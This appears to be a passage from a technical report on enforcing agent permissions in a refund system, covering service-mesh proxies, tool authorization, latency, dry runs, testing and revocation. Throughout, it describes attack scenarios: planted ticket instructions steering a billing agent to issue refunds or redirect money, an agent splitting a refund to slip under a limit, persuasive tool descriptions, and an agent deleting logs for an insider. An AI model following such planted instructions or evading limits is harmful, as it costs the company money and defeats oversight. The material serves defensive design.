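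Forbidding the refund system's agents from holding both permissions as a group would stop all refunds, because every refund requires reading a ticket and writing to the customer. The company instead needs a rule that distinguishes one customer's data from another's.

A gateway can stop the mail agent from sending the text of ticket 5570 to `customer-311` if the text is labeled as readable only by its owner and the staff. But the label has to stay attached as the text passes through two messages and three language models, and label creep may then block useful replies.

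Limits on who may message whom take less work, since the mesh already enforces them. Three agents have six possible one-way links, and the refund system allows only two, from intake to billing and from billing to the mail agent. The address still got from intake to the mail agent by way of billing, so a reviewer has to follow every path through the system. Closing the link from billing to the mail agent would block this path, but then someone else would have to tell the customer about the refund.

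The company can keep the links between agents and restrict what they send over them. If the intake agent sends an order number and a reason chosen from a list instead of free text, the message has no field for an address. This also limits label creep. However, the mail agent's replies would become more formulaic, and a customer with an unusual question would have to wait for a person.

Token exchange is a better remedy for this leak than a rule for the whole group. If the tickets server also requires a token that names the customer, intake can read only the tickets of `customer-311` while it works on that customer's request. Intake then cannot read ticket 5570, and the tickets server can enforce this limit without any information about the mail agent. The limit would also block some legitimate work, such as a refund for a gift where the buyer and the recipient each opened a ticket.

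Other joint effects do need a limit for the group. If the company runs four copies of the billing agent and each may issue 50 refunds a day, a false story about a recall could lead them to issue 200 refunds, each under the 100-dollar ceiling. A shared daily limit of 80 would stop them sooner, but during a real recall it would also delay any refunds after the 80th until someone raised the limit.

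## What enforcement costs in time, computing and finished work

Like the daily limit on refunds, most of the other checks have drawbacks. They add time to each call, use memory, and sometimes block a call the agent needs to make. In a system like the refund company's, the added time is negligible, but wrongly blocked calls can stop a large share of the work.

### Four places for the check

The company can check calls in a sidecar beside each service, in proxies that several services share, in a central gateway, or in a library inside the application.

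Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, compared the first two options by sending 3,200 requests per second to a simple web server that waited 200 milliseconds before each reply. Without a mesh, 99% of requests finished within 220 milliseconds. Istio's sidecars added 380 milliseconds to that time, and Istio's ambient mode added 20.

Encryption explains little of this difference. When the client and server used mutual TLS without a mesh, 99th-percentile latency rose by at most 3%. Much of the sidecars' delay came from parsing HTTP, which the ambient setup didn't do because it used only ztunnel. The refund company would have to add a waypoint to check tool names, and this comparison doesn't show how much delay that would cause.

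*MANATEE* (2026) tested a newer version of Istio with software for mobile networks. Sidecars were 61% slower than ambient mode during a burst of traffic and 11% slower when traffic grew gradually, but the added delay was well below a millisecond. The messages in this test didn't use HTTP, so it didn't measure the overhead of reading tool names either.

Both tests put far more load on the proxies than the refund system would. If each of the 200 daily tickets uses all five permitted tools once, the agents make 1,000 calls a day. Processor time hardly matters at that rate, but every proxy uses memory even when idle. According to Istio's *Performance and Scalability*, a sidecar that handles 1,000 small requests per second uses about 60 MB. With four copies of each agent and one of each tool server, the company would run 16 sidecars, which would need about 960 MB. A single waypoint for the namespace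 also uses about 60 MB, and the ztunnel on each node needs additional memory. Memory use can be higher with many open connections. At 1,600 connections, Bremler Barr and colleagues measured an extra 169 MiB on the server's side and 255 MiB on the client's.

*MESHLIB* (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, 2026) avoids most of the parsing by moving the check into the application. A web service's framework already parses each incoming request, and the Meshlib library compares the parsed request with the rules before the application's own code runs. The library receives its rules from Cilium, a mesh that does much of its work in the operating system's kernel. Cilium keeps sending requests through its own proxy until the library confirms that it has installed the current rules.

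In tests on a ticket-booking application with 37 services, Meshlib had lower latency than Istio, Linkerd (another sidecar mesh) and ordinary Cilium. It used the most memory, but the four setups differed by only a few hundred megabytes out of about 27 GB. The tests ran on one machine, and the application's database became overloaded at about 100 requests per second.

The refund company couldn't adopt Meshlib easily. The library exists only for Java's Spring Boot framework. MCP uses one address for all of a server's tools, so the company would need rules about the `Mcp-Name` header. Meshlib supports header rules, but Mostafaei and Van Liempd tested rules about web addresses and HTTP methods, so its performance with header rules is unknown.

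Mostafaei and Van Liempd acknowledge that a compromised application could bypass a library in its own process. In the refund system, Meshlib would run inside the payments server because it checks incoming requests, so the billing agent couldn't tamper with it. A similar library inside the billing agent would offer little protection if the agent can run its own code.

| Place | Added latency | Memory | Effect of a failure | Can a compromised agent avoid it? |
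|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidecar per service | 380 ms at the 99th percentile under heavy load | About 60 MB each | One copy of a service loses its connections | Perhaps its own sidecar, but not the tool server's |
| Shared ztunnel and waypoint | 20 ms in the same test, without a waypoint | About 60 MB per waypoint | All services on the node, or behind the waypoint, lose their connections | Only by a route that skips the proxies |
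| Central gateway | 1.5 ms at the median in a small test | One process, plus spares | Every agent loses its tools | Only by a route that skips the gateway |
| Library in the tool server | Lowest in Meshlib's tests | A few hundred MB across 37 services | Meshlib returns to Cilium's proxy if it loses contact with Cilium | No, unless the agent also takes over the server |

The latencies come from different tests, so they don't show that a gateway is faster than a sidecar. A gateway usually adds a network hop. The other columns matter more for the refund company. A shared gateway can inspect all tool calls and results, and the provenance checks require this, but the company should run at least two copies so that one crash doesn't stop all refunds.

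### What the authorization checks take

The mesh figures cover carrying and parsing requests and, at most, applying simple access rules. Four groups have timed more detailed checks on agents' calls. Among them, Uppala timed the proxy that hides tools, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao timed AgentCap's tokens, and Ding and colleagues timed ACLE-MCP, which checks the tool server's software just before a call.

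*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) reports measurements of two systems Liu built that authorize every call. One is a gateway with an access list, and the other, HCP, also keeps records of tasks and data in memory. Both blocked all 18 attacks in a scripted benchmark and completed all 25 legitimate workflows.

| System | What the test timed | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
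| Uppala's proxy | One request for a tool list | Median 1.523 ms, 99th percentile 4.426 ms | 1,000 requests on one machine |
| AgentCap | Issuing a token, verifying it, and a three-level delegation chain | Medians of 0.067, 0.080 and 0.151 ms | 10,000 repetitions |
| ACLE-MCP | A whole permitted call | 95th percentile 15.34 ms, against 12.20 ms with OAuth alone | 40 requests per design, in a local simulation with cached server checks |
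| Liu's gateway | A file copy, with one read and one write | 0.03 to 0.10 ms added to a median of 2.28 ms | Two rounds of 1,000 copies on a real MCP server |
| HCP | The same file copy | 0.26 to 0.31 ms added | The same |

AgentCap's figures cover individual steps, while ACLE-MCP's cover a whole call between several services, so this table doesn't show that AgentCap is 100 times faster. Uppala's figure doesn't cover a tool call, and 1.385 of its 1.523 milliseconds went to a database query. A proxy that kept its rules in memory would avoid most of that delay.

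Some of the differences are also noise. In Ding and colleagues' test, two designs that check more than OAuth alone were faster than the OAuth-only design, at 11.06 and 11.57 milliseconds. With 40 requests, the 95th percentile depends on the slowest two or three. The time added by Liu's gateway fell by more than two-thirds from the first round to the second, although only the order of the tests changed.

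The results do agree that a check takes anywhere from a fraction of a millisecond to a few milliseconds on a lightly loaded system.

### A time budget for one run

Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls, each check takes 2 milliseconds, and the model needs 2 seconds to choose each call:

```
checks:       40 × 2 ms  =  0.08 s
model steps:  40 × 2 s   = 80 s
overhead:     0.08 / 80  =  0.1%
```

Even a 20-millisecond check would add only 1% to a two-second step. The model may take longer than two seconds per step. In one of Liu's experiments, a GPT model took a median of 4.6 seconds per request, while a whole tool call, including the check and a simulated service, took less than 0.6 milliseconds.

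Latency matters more when the model doesn't run between calls. If the billing agent writes a script that looks up 5,000 orders one at a time, the checks add 10 seconds to a job that might otherwise take less than a minute. The company could offer a tool that looks up many orders in one call, but a mistaken call would then expose more data.

Proxy overhead also matters when one tool call sets off many others inside the company. If the payments server contacts ten services in turn, the request passes through the proxies ten more times.

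Under heavy load, the more calls an agent makes, the more likely it is to hit a rare delay. If 1% of calls are unusually slow, a run of 40 calls has a 33% chance of including at least one. In Bremler Barr and colleagues' test, the slowest 1% of calls took at least 380 milliseconds longer with sidecars than without. When the target was 12,800 requests per second, the sidecars couldn't keep up, and the test program reached only 6,868.

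A check that contacts another service can also slow down when that service is busy. ACLE-MCP saves time by reusing the results of recent checks on a tool server. When Ding and colleagues turned off this reuse, the number of server checks rose from 27 to 210, and 95th-percentile latency rose from 21.84 to 23.45 milliseconds. The evidence was simulated, so real hardware could take much longer.

Keeping records can take more computing resources than making decisions. In Liu's test, HCP's memory use grew by 7.7 MB over 1,000 file copies because it kept every task and audit entry, while the gateway's grew by 0.7 MB. If a refund produced as many records as a file copy, 200 tickets a day would add about 1.5 MB, or 560 MB over a year. The company would have to move old records to disk, which HCP doesn't yet do.

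Putting the rules in the model's prompt also adds computing, and it doesn't reliably enforce them. Uppala estimates that a list of 500 permitted tools would add about 25,000 tokens to every request, or about a million tokens over 40 model steps.

### When the policy refuses legitimate calls

Suppose the policy wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate calls, each refusal is independent of the others, and one refusal ends the task. A 50-call task then finishes about 60% of the time:

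```
chance of finishing = (1 − refusal rate)^calls
                    = 0.99^50
                    = 0.605
```

| Wrongly refused calls | 5-call task | 50-call task | 200-call task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% finish | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 1% | 95.1% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 5% | 77.4% | 7.7% | Almost none |

A policy can therefore look accurate when measured per call and still cause long tasks to fail. The refund system makes about five calls per ticket, so it can tolerate a refusal rate that would make a research or coding agent useless.

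Refusals in real systems are rarely independent. The 100-dollar limit blocks every expensive coat and no cheap shirts, so the same kind of task keeps failing. With ten refusals across 20 tasks of 50 calls each, about eight tasks would be expected to fail if the refusals were independent. If all ten happen in one task, the other 19 finish. The company therefore learns more from counting unfinished tasks than from counting refused calls.

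Liu's live tests give a rough idea of how much less work agents finish under strict rules. The rules let three models read anything but make only the changes in the benchmark's own solution to each task. In runs without attacks, the models completed 68 of 69 tasks with no checks, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with HCP. Both the gateway and HCP lowered the completion rate by about ten percentage points, even though the rules came from a correct solution.

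Liu replayed the 241 refused changes from this experiment and an earlier one. Loosening the rules to ignore trivial mismatches, such as a capital letter or a postal code after a city, would have allowed none of them. In 219 cases, the agent's call differed in substance from the benchmark's solution. Some of these calls were probably mistakes, but the drop in finished tasks suggests that others were acceptable ways of doing the job. Allowing all 241 changes would have let four attacks succeed.

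The type of rule also affects how much work is lost. In another experiment, Liu used prescribed calls to real MCP servers. One rule blocked all outgoing data after the agent had read a secret. This prevented leaks of correctly labeled secrets but also blocked an unrelated note. A second design gave the agent a reference to the secret instead of its text and let only approved destinations receive the content. It prevented the same leaks through the reference and allowed the note, but it couldn't stop the agent from sending a secret whose text the agent already had. Neither design protected unlabeled secrets.

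### Retries, refusal messages and approvals

If an agent recovers from most refusals, fewer tasks fail. With a 1% refusal rate and recovery in 80% of cases, only 0.2% of calls end the task:

```
chance of finishing = (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)^50 = 0.998^50 = 0.905
```

Retrying the same call helps only if the cause is temporary, such as an expired token or an overloaded policy service. A fixed rule will refuse the call every time, and each attempt uses another model step. In AgentCap, retries can make things worse because every refusal lowers the agent's trust score. With the default settings, three refusals lower the score from 0.8 to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. The agent can no longer make changes after the second refusal, and AgentCap isolates it after the third. A single wrong rule could therefore stop all of an agent's work if the agent keeps retrying.

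A clear message helps the agent choose something better than a retry. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao return the reason for each refusal so that the agent can look for a permitted alternative, though AgentCap still reduced success on clean tasks. For the coat, the proxy could return:

```
Refused: issue_refund allows at most 10000 cents.
Retrying will not help. Assign this ticket to a person.
```

The intake or billing agent would need a permitted way to assign the ticket, or the company's ordinary code would have to assign it after the refusal. An agent that learns the limit from the message may split the 140-dollar refund into two payments of 70 dollars, so the payments server has to limit the total for each order. Attackers can also learn from detailed messages, so the company can send the agent a short reason and keep the rest in its log.

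A person can approve a call that a fixed rule would refuse, but only if the person is available and pays attention. If each review takes a minute, reviewing all 200 daily refunds takes three hours and 20 minutes, while reviewing 5% of them takes ten minutes. Each review request also delays its ticket, and a five-minute wait is 3,750 times as long as the 40 checks in the time budget combined.

People who approve prompts out of habit give little protection, but refusing everything blocks legitimate work. In Liu's scripted benchmark, a basic set of controls let 11 of 18 attacks through when a simulated operator approved every request, and 24 of 25 legitimate workflows finished. When the operator refused all high-risk requests, three attacks got through, but only 14 workflows finished. The gateway and HCP did better on both measures because an approval couldn't replace a missing permission.

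An approval should also apply to one specific call. In MCP's July 2026 version, a server can respond to a call with a question for the user. HCP adds protected data to this response that ties the approval to the caller, the exact request and an expiry time. The agent's software returns the data with the user's answer, and the server accepts the data only once. Before acting, the server checks the agent's permission again, in case the company withdrew it during the wait. None of this proves that a person read the request, so the agent's model must not be able to supply the answer.

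### The work of keeping declarations current

The ticket-booking application in Meshlib's tests needed 126 rules for its 37 services, or about 3.4 per service. Mostafaei and Van Liempd derived them from the connections they observed between services. Rules for this kind of software need to change mainly when developers change the code. An agent's rules may also need to change when the company switches models, because the new model may solve the same task with different calls.

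The number of possible permissions grows quickly. With 30 agents and 40 servers of six tools each, the refund company would have 30 × 240 = 7,200 agent-tool pairs. Default deny keeps the work manageable because the company lists only the pairs it allows, which come to 150 if each agent needs five tools. If each permission changes twice a year and a review takes 20 minutes, reviews take 100 hours a year. These numbers are only illustrative, but the work depends more on how often permissions change than on how many tools exist.

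Duplicate rules take extra work to maintain. Billing's right to issue refunds appears in the declaration, the network rule, the mesh rule, the tool rule and the argument limit. If a developer renames `issue_refund` but doesn't update all five, refunds stop. The company should generate the other rules from the declaration so that people edit and review only one file.

A team that waits three days for the review of each new tool will be tempted to request access to a whole server next time. The company can make narrow requests easier by approving a single read-only tool within hours and reserving longer reviews for tools that move money or send data outside the company.

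### When the policy service is down

Some proxies store their rules locally and can keep applying the last version if the central policy service stops. New permissions and revocations then don't take effect until the service returns. If a proxy checks each call with an external service and that service stops, the proxy must either fail open, which lets the call through, or fail closed, which refuses it.

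AgentCap fails closed, and so does ACLE-MCP for protected calls. Ding and colleagues apply the same principle when policies conflict or a policy's version is missing. Uncertainty can raise a call's risk class but never lower it.

If the policy service works 99.9% of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Failing closed would delay some refunds by up to 43 minutes, which few customers would notice. Failing open would leave the payments server without these checks for the same period. An attacker could also try to time an outage by planting an instruction that might lead an agent to flood the policy service with requests until it stops responding.

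The choice between failing open and failing closed is harder for an agent that restarts failed servers. The fault it should repair may also have stopped the policy service, so failing closed could prolong the outage. The company could store rules in the proxy that allow such an agent a few emergency actions during an outage and block all its other actions.

For low-risk reads, a proxy can reuse a recent decision. If the decision to let intake call `read_ticket` stays cached for five minutes, a short outage doesn't stop the agent from reading tickets. But if the company withdraws that permission, intake could keep reading tickets for up to five more minutes.

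## Testing, rolling out and revoking permissions

A cached decision can keep a withdrawn permission alive for five minutes, but a mistake in the policy can last until someone notices it. The refund company can catch most such mistakes by introducing a policy in four steps:

1. Analyze the rules before any proxy loads them.
2. Load them in log-only mode, in which the proxies record what they would refuse but let every request through.
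3. Enforce them for one agent.
4. Extend enforcement to the other agents, one at a time.

In a trial by Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone, AI agents turn contracts into network access policies. According to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*, each policy goes through a dry run, then human approval of any high-risk identity change, then a controlled rollout. The companies also give the system conflicting or incomplete data to find weaknesses in its decisions.

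### Analyzing the policy

Two rules that each look reasonable can still conflict. AgentCap's analyzer found such a conflict in the customer-service policy that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested. The policy has eight permissions and prohibits six of the 28 possible pairs.

No agent could ever obtain the permission to delete a customer, because a prerequisite and an exclusion rule contradicted each other. These two rules would cause the same fault in the refund system:

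```
issue_refund requires a valid get_order permission
no agent may hold get_order and issue_refund in one session
```

Billing can't get the refund permission, because the permission requires `get_order` and the exclusion rule forbids holding both. Without the analysis, the company would discover the conflict when every refund failed. A developer in a hurry might then delete the exclusion rule and lose whatever protection it gave.

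A policy's author can also list the permissions each task needs, and the analyzer checks whether an agent could hold all of them together. After Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao corrected a similar conflict in a banking policy with 11 permissions (55 pairs), the analyzer confirmed that an agent could hold the permissions needed for each of the six tasks. It doesn't detect untrusted data fields that nobody labeled as such, and some attacks on GPT-4o got through because of this.

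A company without AgentCap can write a short script that turns the mesh's rules back into agent-tool pairs and compares them with the declaration. The script should find five pairs for the refund system. If it finds a sixth, someone has widened a rule without changing the declaration.

### Dry runs in Istio

Istio's log-only mode is called dry run. An operator turns it on by adding an annotation to an authorization policy:

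```yaml
metadata:
  name: payments-callers
  namespace: refunds
  annotations: { "istio.io/dry-run": "true" }
```

In Istio's demonstration, a policy in dry-run mode forbids requests to the path `/headers`. The operator sends 20 requests to that path, and they succeed with status 200. The proxy's log shows which rule would have blocked them:

```
shadow denied, matched policy ns[foo]-policy[deny-path-headers]-rule[0]
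```

These lines appear only in the debug log, so Alibaba Cloud's instructions first raise the log level for the proxy's access filter.

A dry-run policy also grants no access. If the company already enforces `allow-nothing` and adds `payments-callers` as a dry run, the proxy will block every refund. Both policies therefore need the annotation during the trial. This leaves the servers open, so the company should run the trial on a test copy or keep the network rules in force.

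The log doesn't always show which policy caused a refusal. A policy that allows only listed callers refuses everyone else because no rule matches, so the log may have no rule to record. In *Authorizaion Policy Logs*, a question on Istio's forum, a user had entered the wrong service account in such a policy, and the log showed the refusals but not the policy's name.

The log also covers only the requests that agents happen to make. Suppose one ticket in 1,000 needs an unusual but legitimate call. With 200 tickets a day, the chance of seeing that call at least once is:

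```
one day:    1 − 0.999^200  = 18%
two weeks:  1 − 0.999^2800 = 94%
```

A dry run can't show what an agent would do after a refusal, because the agent never receives one. The agent might stop, or it might try a more powerful tool, as many models do after failures. The dry-run log also omits traffic that bypasses the proxy. *add dry-run annotation* (yangminzhu, 2021) introduced the feature for authorization policies only, so the team has to test its NetworkPolicies separately.

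### Calls that must succeed and calls that must fail

A test program can send requests under each agent's identity and compare the results with a fixed list. These calls must succeed:

| Call | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Intake reads an open ticket and adds a note | The note appears on the ticket |
| Billing looks up order A-1042 and refunds 4,000 cents to its owner | The payments server makes one refund |
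| The mail agent replies to `customer-311` | The customer receives one message |
| Each agent contacts `models.example` | The language model answers |

These calls must fail:

| Call | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| The mail agent calls `issue_refund` | The mesh rule at the payments server |
| Billing calls `get_refund_status`, a hidden tool, by name | The tool rule |
| Billing names `issue_refund` in the header and another tool in the body | The payments server, or a proxy that reads the body |
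| Billing requests a refund of 14,000 cents | The argument limit |
| Billing refunds another customer's order | The payments server's check of the order's owner |
| Billing repeats a refund with the same idempotency key | The payments server, which must not pay twice |
| Billing connects directly to the payments server, avoiding the gateway | The network rule and the server's own access rule |
| A pod labeled `app: billing` calls the payments server under another service account | The certificate check |
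| Intake contacts an undeclared host | The egress gateway, or the NetworkPolicy if intake avoids the gateway |

The test program should run in the agent's pod and leave out the language model. If the model did not make a forbidden call, the test would pass even though the proxy had blocked nothing. The team can test the model separately by giving it malicious tickets.

A forbidden call can also fail for a reason unrelated to permissions, such as the payments server being down. The program should send a permitted call before and after each forbidden one, and check the log to see which component refused the forbidden call. Where two controls should stop the same call, as with the direct connection, the team can switch off one at a time in the test system to check that the other still stops it.

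The refund system is small enough to test all 72 agent-tool pairs. Five calls should succeed and 67 should fail. The test system needs fake customers and money, because a faulty rule would let a forbidden tool run. The team should repeat the tests after changing the policy, the proxy software or the language model.

### Enforcing the rules for one agent first

The mail agent is a good place to start because it has one tool and a wrong refusal only delays a message. But Istio applies a policy at the server that receives the request, so enforcing the mail server's policy doesn't enforce everything in the mail agent's declaration. The mail agent could still call the payments server while that server's policy is in dry run. A temporary policy at the other three servers closes this gap:

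```yaml
action: DENY
rules:
  - from:
      - source:
          principals: ["shop.example/ns/refunds/sa/mail"]
```

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and reducing them after failures. The company should decide beforehand what would trigger a rollback, such as more than two tickets a day left unfinished because of a refusal. It should then restore the previous rules rather than switch off enforcement, which would reopen all 72 pairs.

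### Signs that a permission is wrong

After the rollout, the logs can reveal faults that the tests missed.

| Sign | Likely cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| No agent has used a permission for 90 days | The task changed, or the permission serves a rare case | Remove it, or have its owner record the rare case and set a new review date |
| Refusals suddenly increase | A new rule, a new model or an attack | Group refusals by rule and ticket, then restore the old rule or stop the ticket |
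| One identity calls both `issue_refund` and `send_reply` | Two agents share a service account | Give each agent its own account and refuse the `default` account |
| An identity has no running agent | Someone removed the agent but left its registration | Compare registrations with running agents and delete leftovers |
| A tool differs from its approved version | An update, or tampering | Block the tool until someone reviews the change |

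Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* lists leftover identities and "identity drift" among the risks of agents. Drift occurs when an agent gains new abilities but keeps its old level of trust. Switching the agent to a new language model can cause drift even if its name and permissions stay the same.

Changes to a tool are easy to miss because a tool rule checks only the tool's name. Suppose the company removed `destination` from `issue_refund`, and a developer later puts it back. The proxy still allows the tool, and a malicious ticket can again redirect the money. A changed description can also cause harm, because the agent's model reads it when choosing a tool. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

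The directorate recommends an approved list of tools and versions, with regular checks that they are still secure. The refund company could store a cryptographic hash of each approved definition, together with the hash of the server's container image:

```yaml
approved:
  payments:
    image: sha256:41be...
    issue_refund: sha256:9c07...  # name, description, argument schema
```

A gateway can compute the second hash whenever a server returns its tool list, and remove the tool if the result differs. The server's code can also change while the description stays the same. Checking the image detects this on the refund company's own servers, and attested tool servers offer a stronger check. If another company runs the server, the refund company may only be able to repeat its tests and look for different results.

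### Keeping records that agents can't change

An investigator needs to know more than that the proxy allowed a call. A useful record might look like this:

```
10:42:07 caller=spiffe://shop.example/ns/refunds/sa/billing
         user=customer-311 ticket=5581 tool=issue_refund order=A-1042
         decision=allow rule=billing-refunds policy=v41 token=7c1e
```

The policy version matters because the rule may have changed by the time anyone reads the record. AgentCap creates the decision and its record in the same step from the same values, so a developer can't forget to log a decision. It also records refusals, with the exact reason for each.

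The proxy records whether it allowed a refund, but not whether the payments server made it. The company should therefore compare the proxy's records with the payments server's every day. A refund with no matching decision at the proxy suggests that someone bypassed the proxy.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the evidence because its permissions allow it. The directorate recommends denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it.

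The company can make changes to the log detectable by including the hash of the previous record in each new one. If someone edits an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so the company should also store the latest hash in a system that the agents and their operators can't change.

### Revoking access that is already in use

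Suppose the company discovers at 10:42 that the billing agent is following a planted instruction. If an operator deletes the agent's SPIRE registration, the agent can't renew its certificate, but the current one works until 11:00. The agent could make 216 more refunds in those 18 minutes at one every five seconds. With a $100 limit on each refund, the company could lose $21,600, or $8,000 if it also enforces the shared limit of 80 refunds a day.

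A revocation list, which tells proxies to refuse certain credentials before they expire, works faster. If the proxies fetch the list every 30 seconds, the billing agent can make about six more refunds, worth up to 600 dollars. A rule that denies the agent by name has the same effect once it reaches the proxies, and it also covers any new credentials the agent gets.

Neither helps if the proxy checks access only when a connection opens, because billing's connection to the payments server may already be open. A proxy that checks each request will refuse the next refund on the old connection. Otherwise the operator has to close the connection, for example by restarting the agent's pods after blocking its identity. To test this, the team can open a connection, revoke access, and send another request on the same connection.

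| Method | Delay before it works | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Up to the remaining lifetime | Connections that opened before the credential expired |
| Revocation list or deny rule | The time until the proxies receive it | Open connections, if the proxy doesn't check each request |
| Closing connections | Almost immediate | Work the server has already accepted |

Short lifetimes also do little against an agent that works quickly. In one of Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's scenarios, a system with only time limits and call budgets let eight calls through before the budget ran out. AgentCap completed the intended work and blocked all three malicious calls.

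None of these methods reverses a completed refund, so the company has to ask the card processor to recover the money. The operator also has to revoke any credentials the agent holds at outside services. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) suggests SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, as one way to do this.

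A restarted agent may read the same malicious ticket again or find the planted text in its saved notes. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the US agencies recommend confirming that an incident is contained before agents resume work.

### Automatic revocation by trust score

AgentCap can revoke permissions without waiting for an operator. Each agent has a trust score between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.8. An anomaly, such as a refused call, lowers the score by 30%, and a normal outcome moves it 1% of the way toward 1:

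```
after an anomaly:        new score = score × 0.7
after a normal outcome:  new score = score + 0.01 × (1 − score)
```

Three anomalies in a row therefore lower the score to 0.560, 0.392 and 0.274, at which point AgentCap isolates the agent.

Recovery is slow. After the first anomaly, the score is 0.44 below 1, and it has to come within 0.20 of 1 to return to 0.8. Each normal outcome reduces the distance by 1%, so the number of outcomes n must satisfy:

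```
0.44 × 0.99^n ≤ 0.20
n ≥ ln(0.20 / 0.44) / ln(0.99) = 78.5
```

It therefore takes 79 normal outcomes to undo one anomaly. Billing makes two calls per ticket, or 400 a day, so recovery takes about a fifth of a day's work if its four copies share a score, and about four-fifths if each copy has its own.

A high threshold on a single permission makes this worse. AgentCap's sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8, the default starting score, to send money. With these settings, one anomaly blocks all payments until the agent's score recovers. If the agent tries to pay two more times, AgentCap isolates it.

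An attacker can exploit this with a ticket that asks the billing agent to delete a customer, change a payout account and correct a balance by hand. If the agent tries all three, the policy refuses every call, and AgentCap then isolates the agent. The attacker gains no access but stops legitimate refunds. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 settings, in which isolation followed one to ten anomalies. With the slowest decay, an attacker would need to provoke ten refusals instead of three.

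The company could keep a separate score for each ticket, so that a malicious ticket stops only its own processing. An attacker could then regain a full score by opening a new ticket, so the company would also need an alert for repeated refusals across tickets. Isolating the whole agent makes more sense when its credentials may have been stolen, or when refusals occur in many unrelated tickets.

### What official guidance asks an assessor to check

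Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on May 1, 2026, according to NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). An assessor could turn its recommendations into requests for evidence:

| Recommendation | Evidence from the refund company |
|---|---|
| Give each agent its own cryptographic identity | Three service accounts, with no leftover registrations |
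| Limit privileges to the task | The declaration and the results of the 72-pair test |
| Check identity and authorization for every request | A test in which a revoked permission fails on the next call |
| Use only approved tools and versions | Stored hashes, and a test with a changed tool |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Records of refunds that the proxy refused and a person handled |
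| Keep agents from changing logs | A failed attempt to delete a record under an agent's identity |
| Test the response to a compromised agent | The date and measured delay of the last revocation drill |

The guidance also says that organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The billing agent pays out money and reads customer records, so an assessor may object even if every test passes. The company would have to show that its limits keep the risk low, or require a person to approve each refund.

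In a February 2026 draft paper from NIST, Booth and colleagues ask the public how organizations should revoke agents' keys, set least privilege when agents' actions are unpredictable, and protect logs from tampering. An assessor can ask the company the same questions, but the draft sets no standard for the answers.

In September, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence outlined a demonstration of agent identity and authorization in software development, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece by a security company's chief executive. On October 27, NIST followed with ten design tenets, which call for minimal, temporary and revocable access and for records that agents can't alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST says current technology doesn't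 fully meet all ten, and it has yet to publish its practical guide.

NIST and two other US agencies also published ten incident-response practices on October 16, aimed mainly at organizations that train or evaluate agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's controls. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, actions caused by prompt injection don't count, because an attacker instructed them. The company needs to investigate and contain both a billing agent that bypasses a limit after a timeout and one that obeys a malicious ticket, but only the first could cause a control incident.

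OWASP, a community project on software security, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. An assessor can use this list of risks to find missing tests. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that a World Bank specialist drew on the list to recommend separate, time-limited credentials for agents and a register of trusted agents.

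None of these documents binds the refund company by itself. The six agencies' guidance is advisory, NIST's project is still collecting comments, the incident practices are voluntary, and OWASP cannot impose rules. A contract can still make any of them mandatory. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's client alert, cites US procurement requirements and the EU AI Act as reasons to expect more compliance demands, and advises companies to keep records of how they reduce risk.
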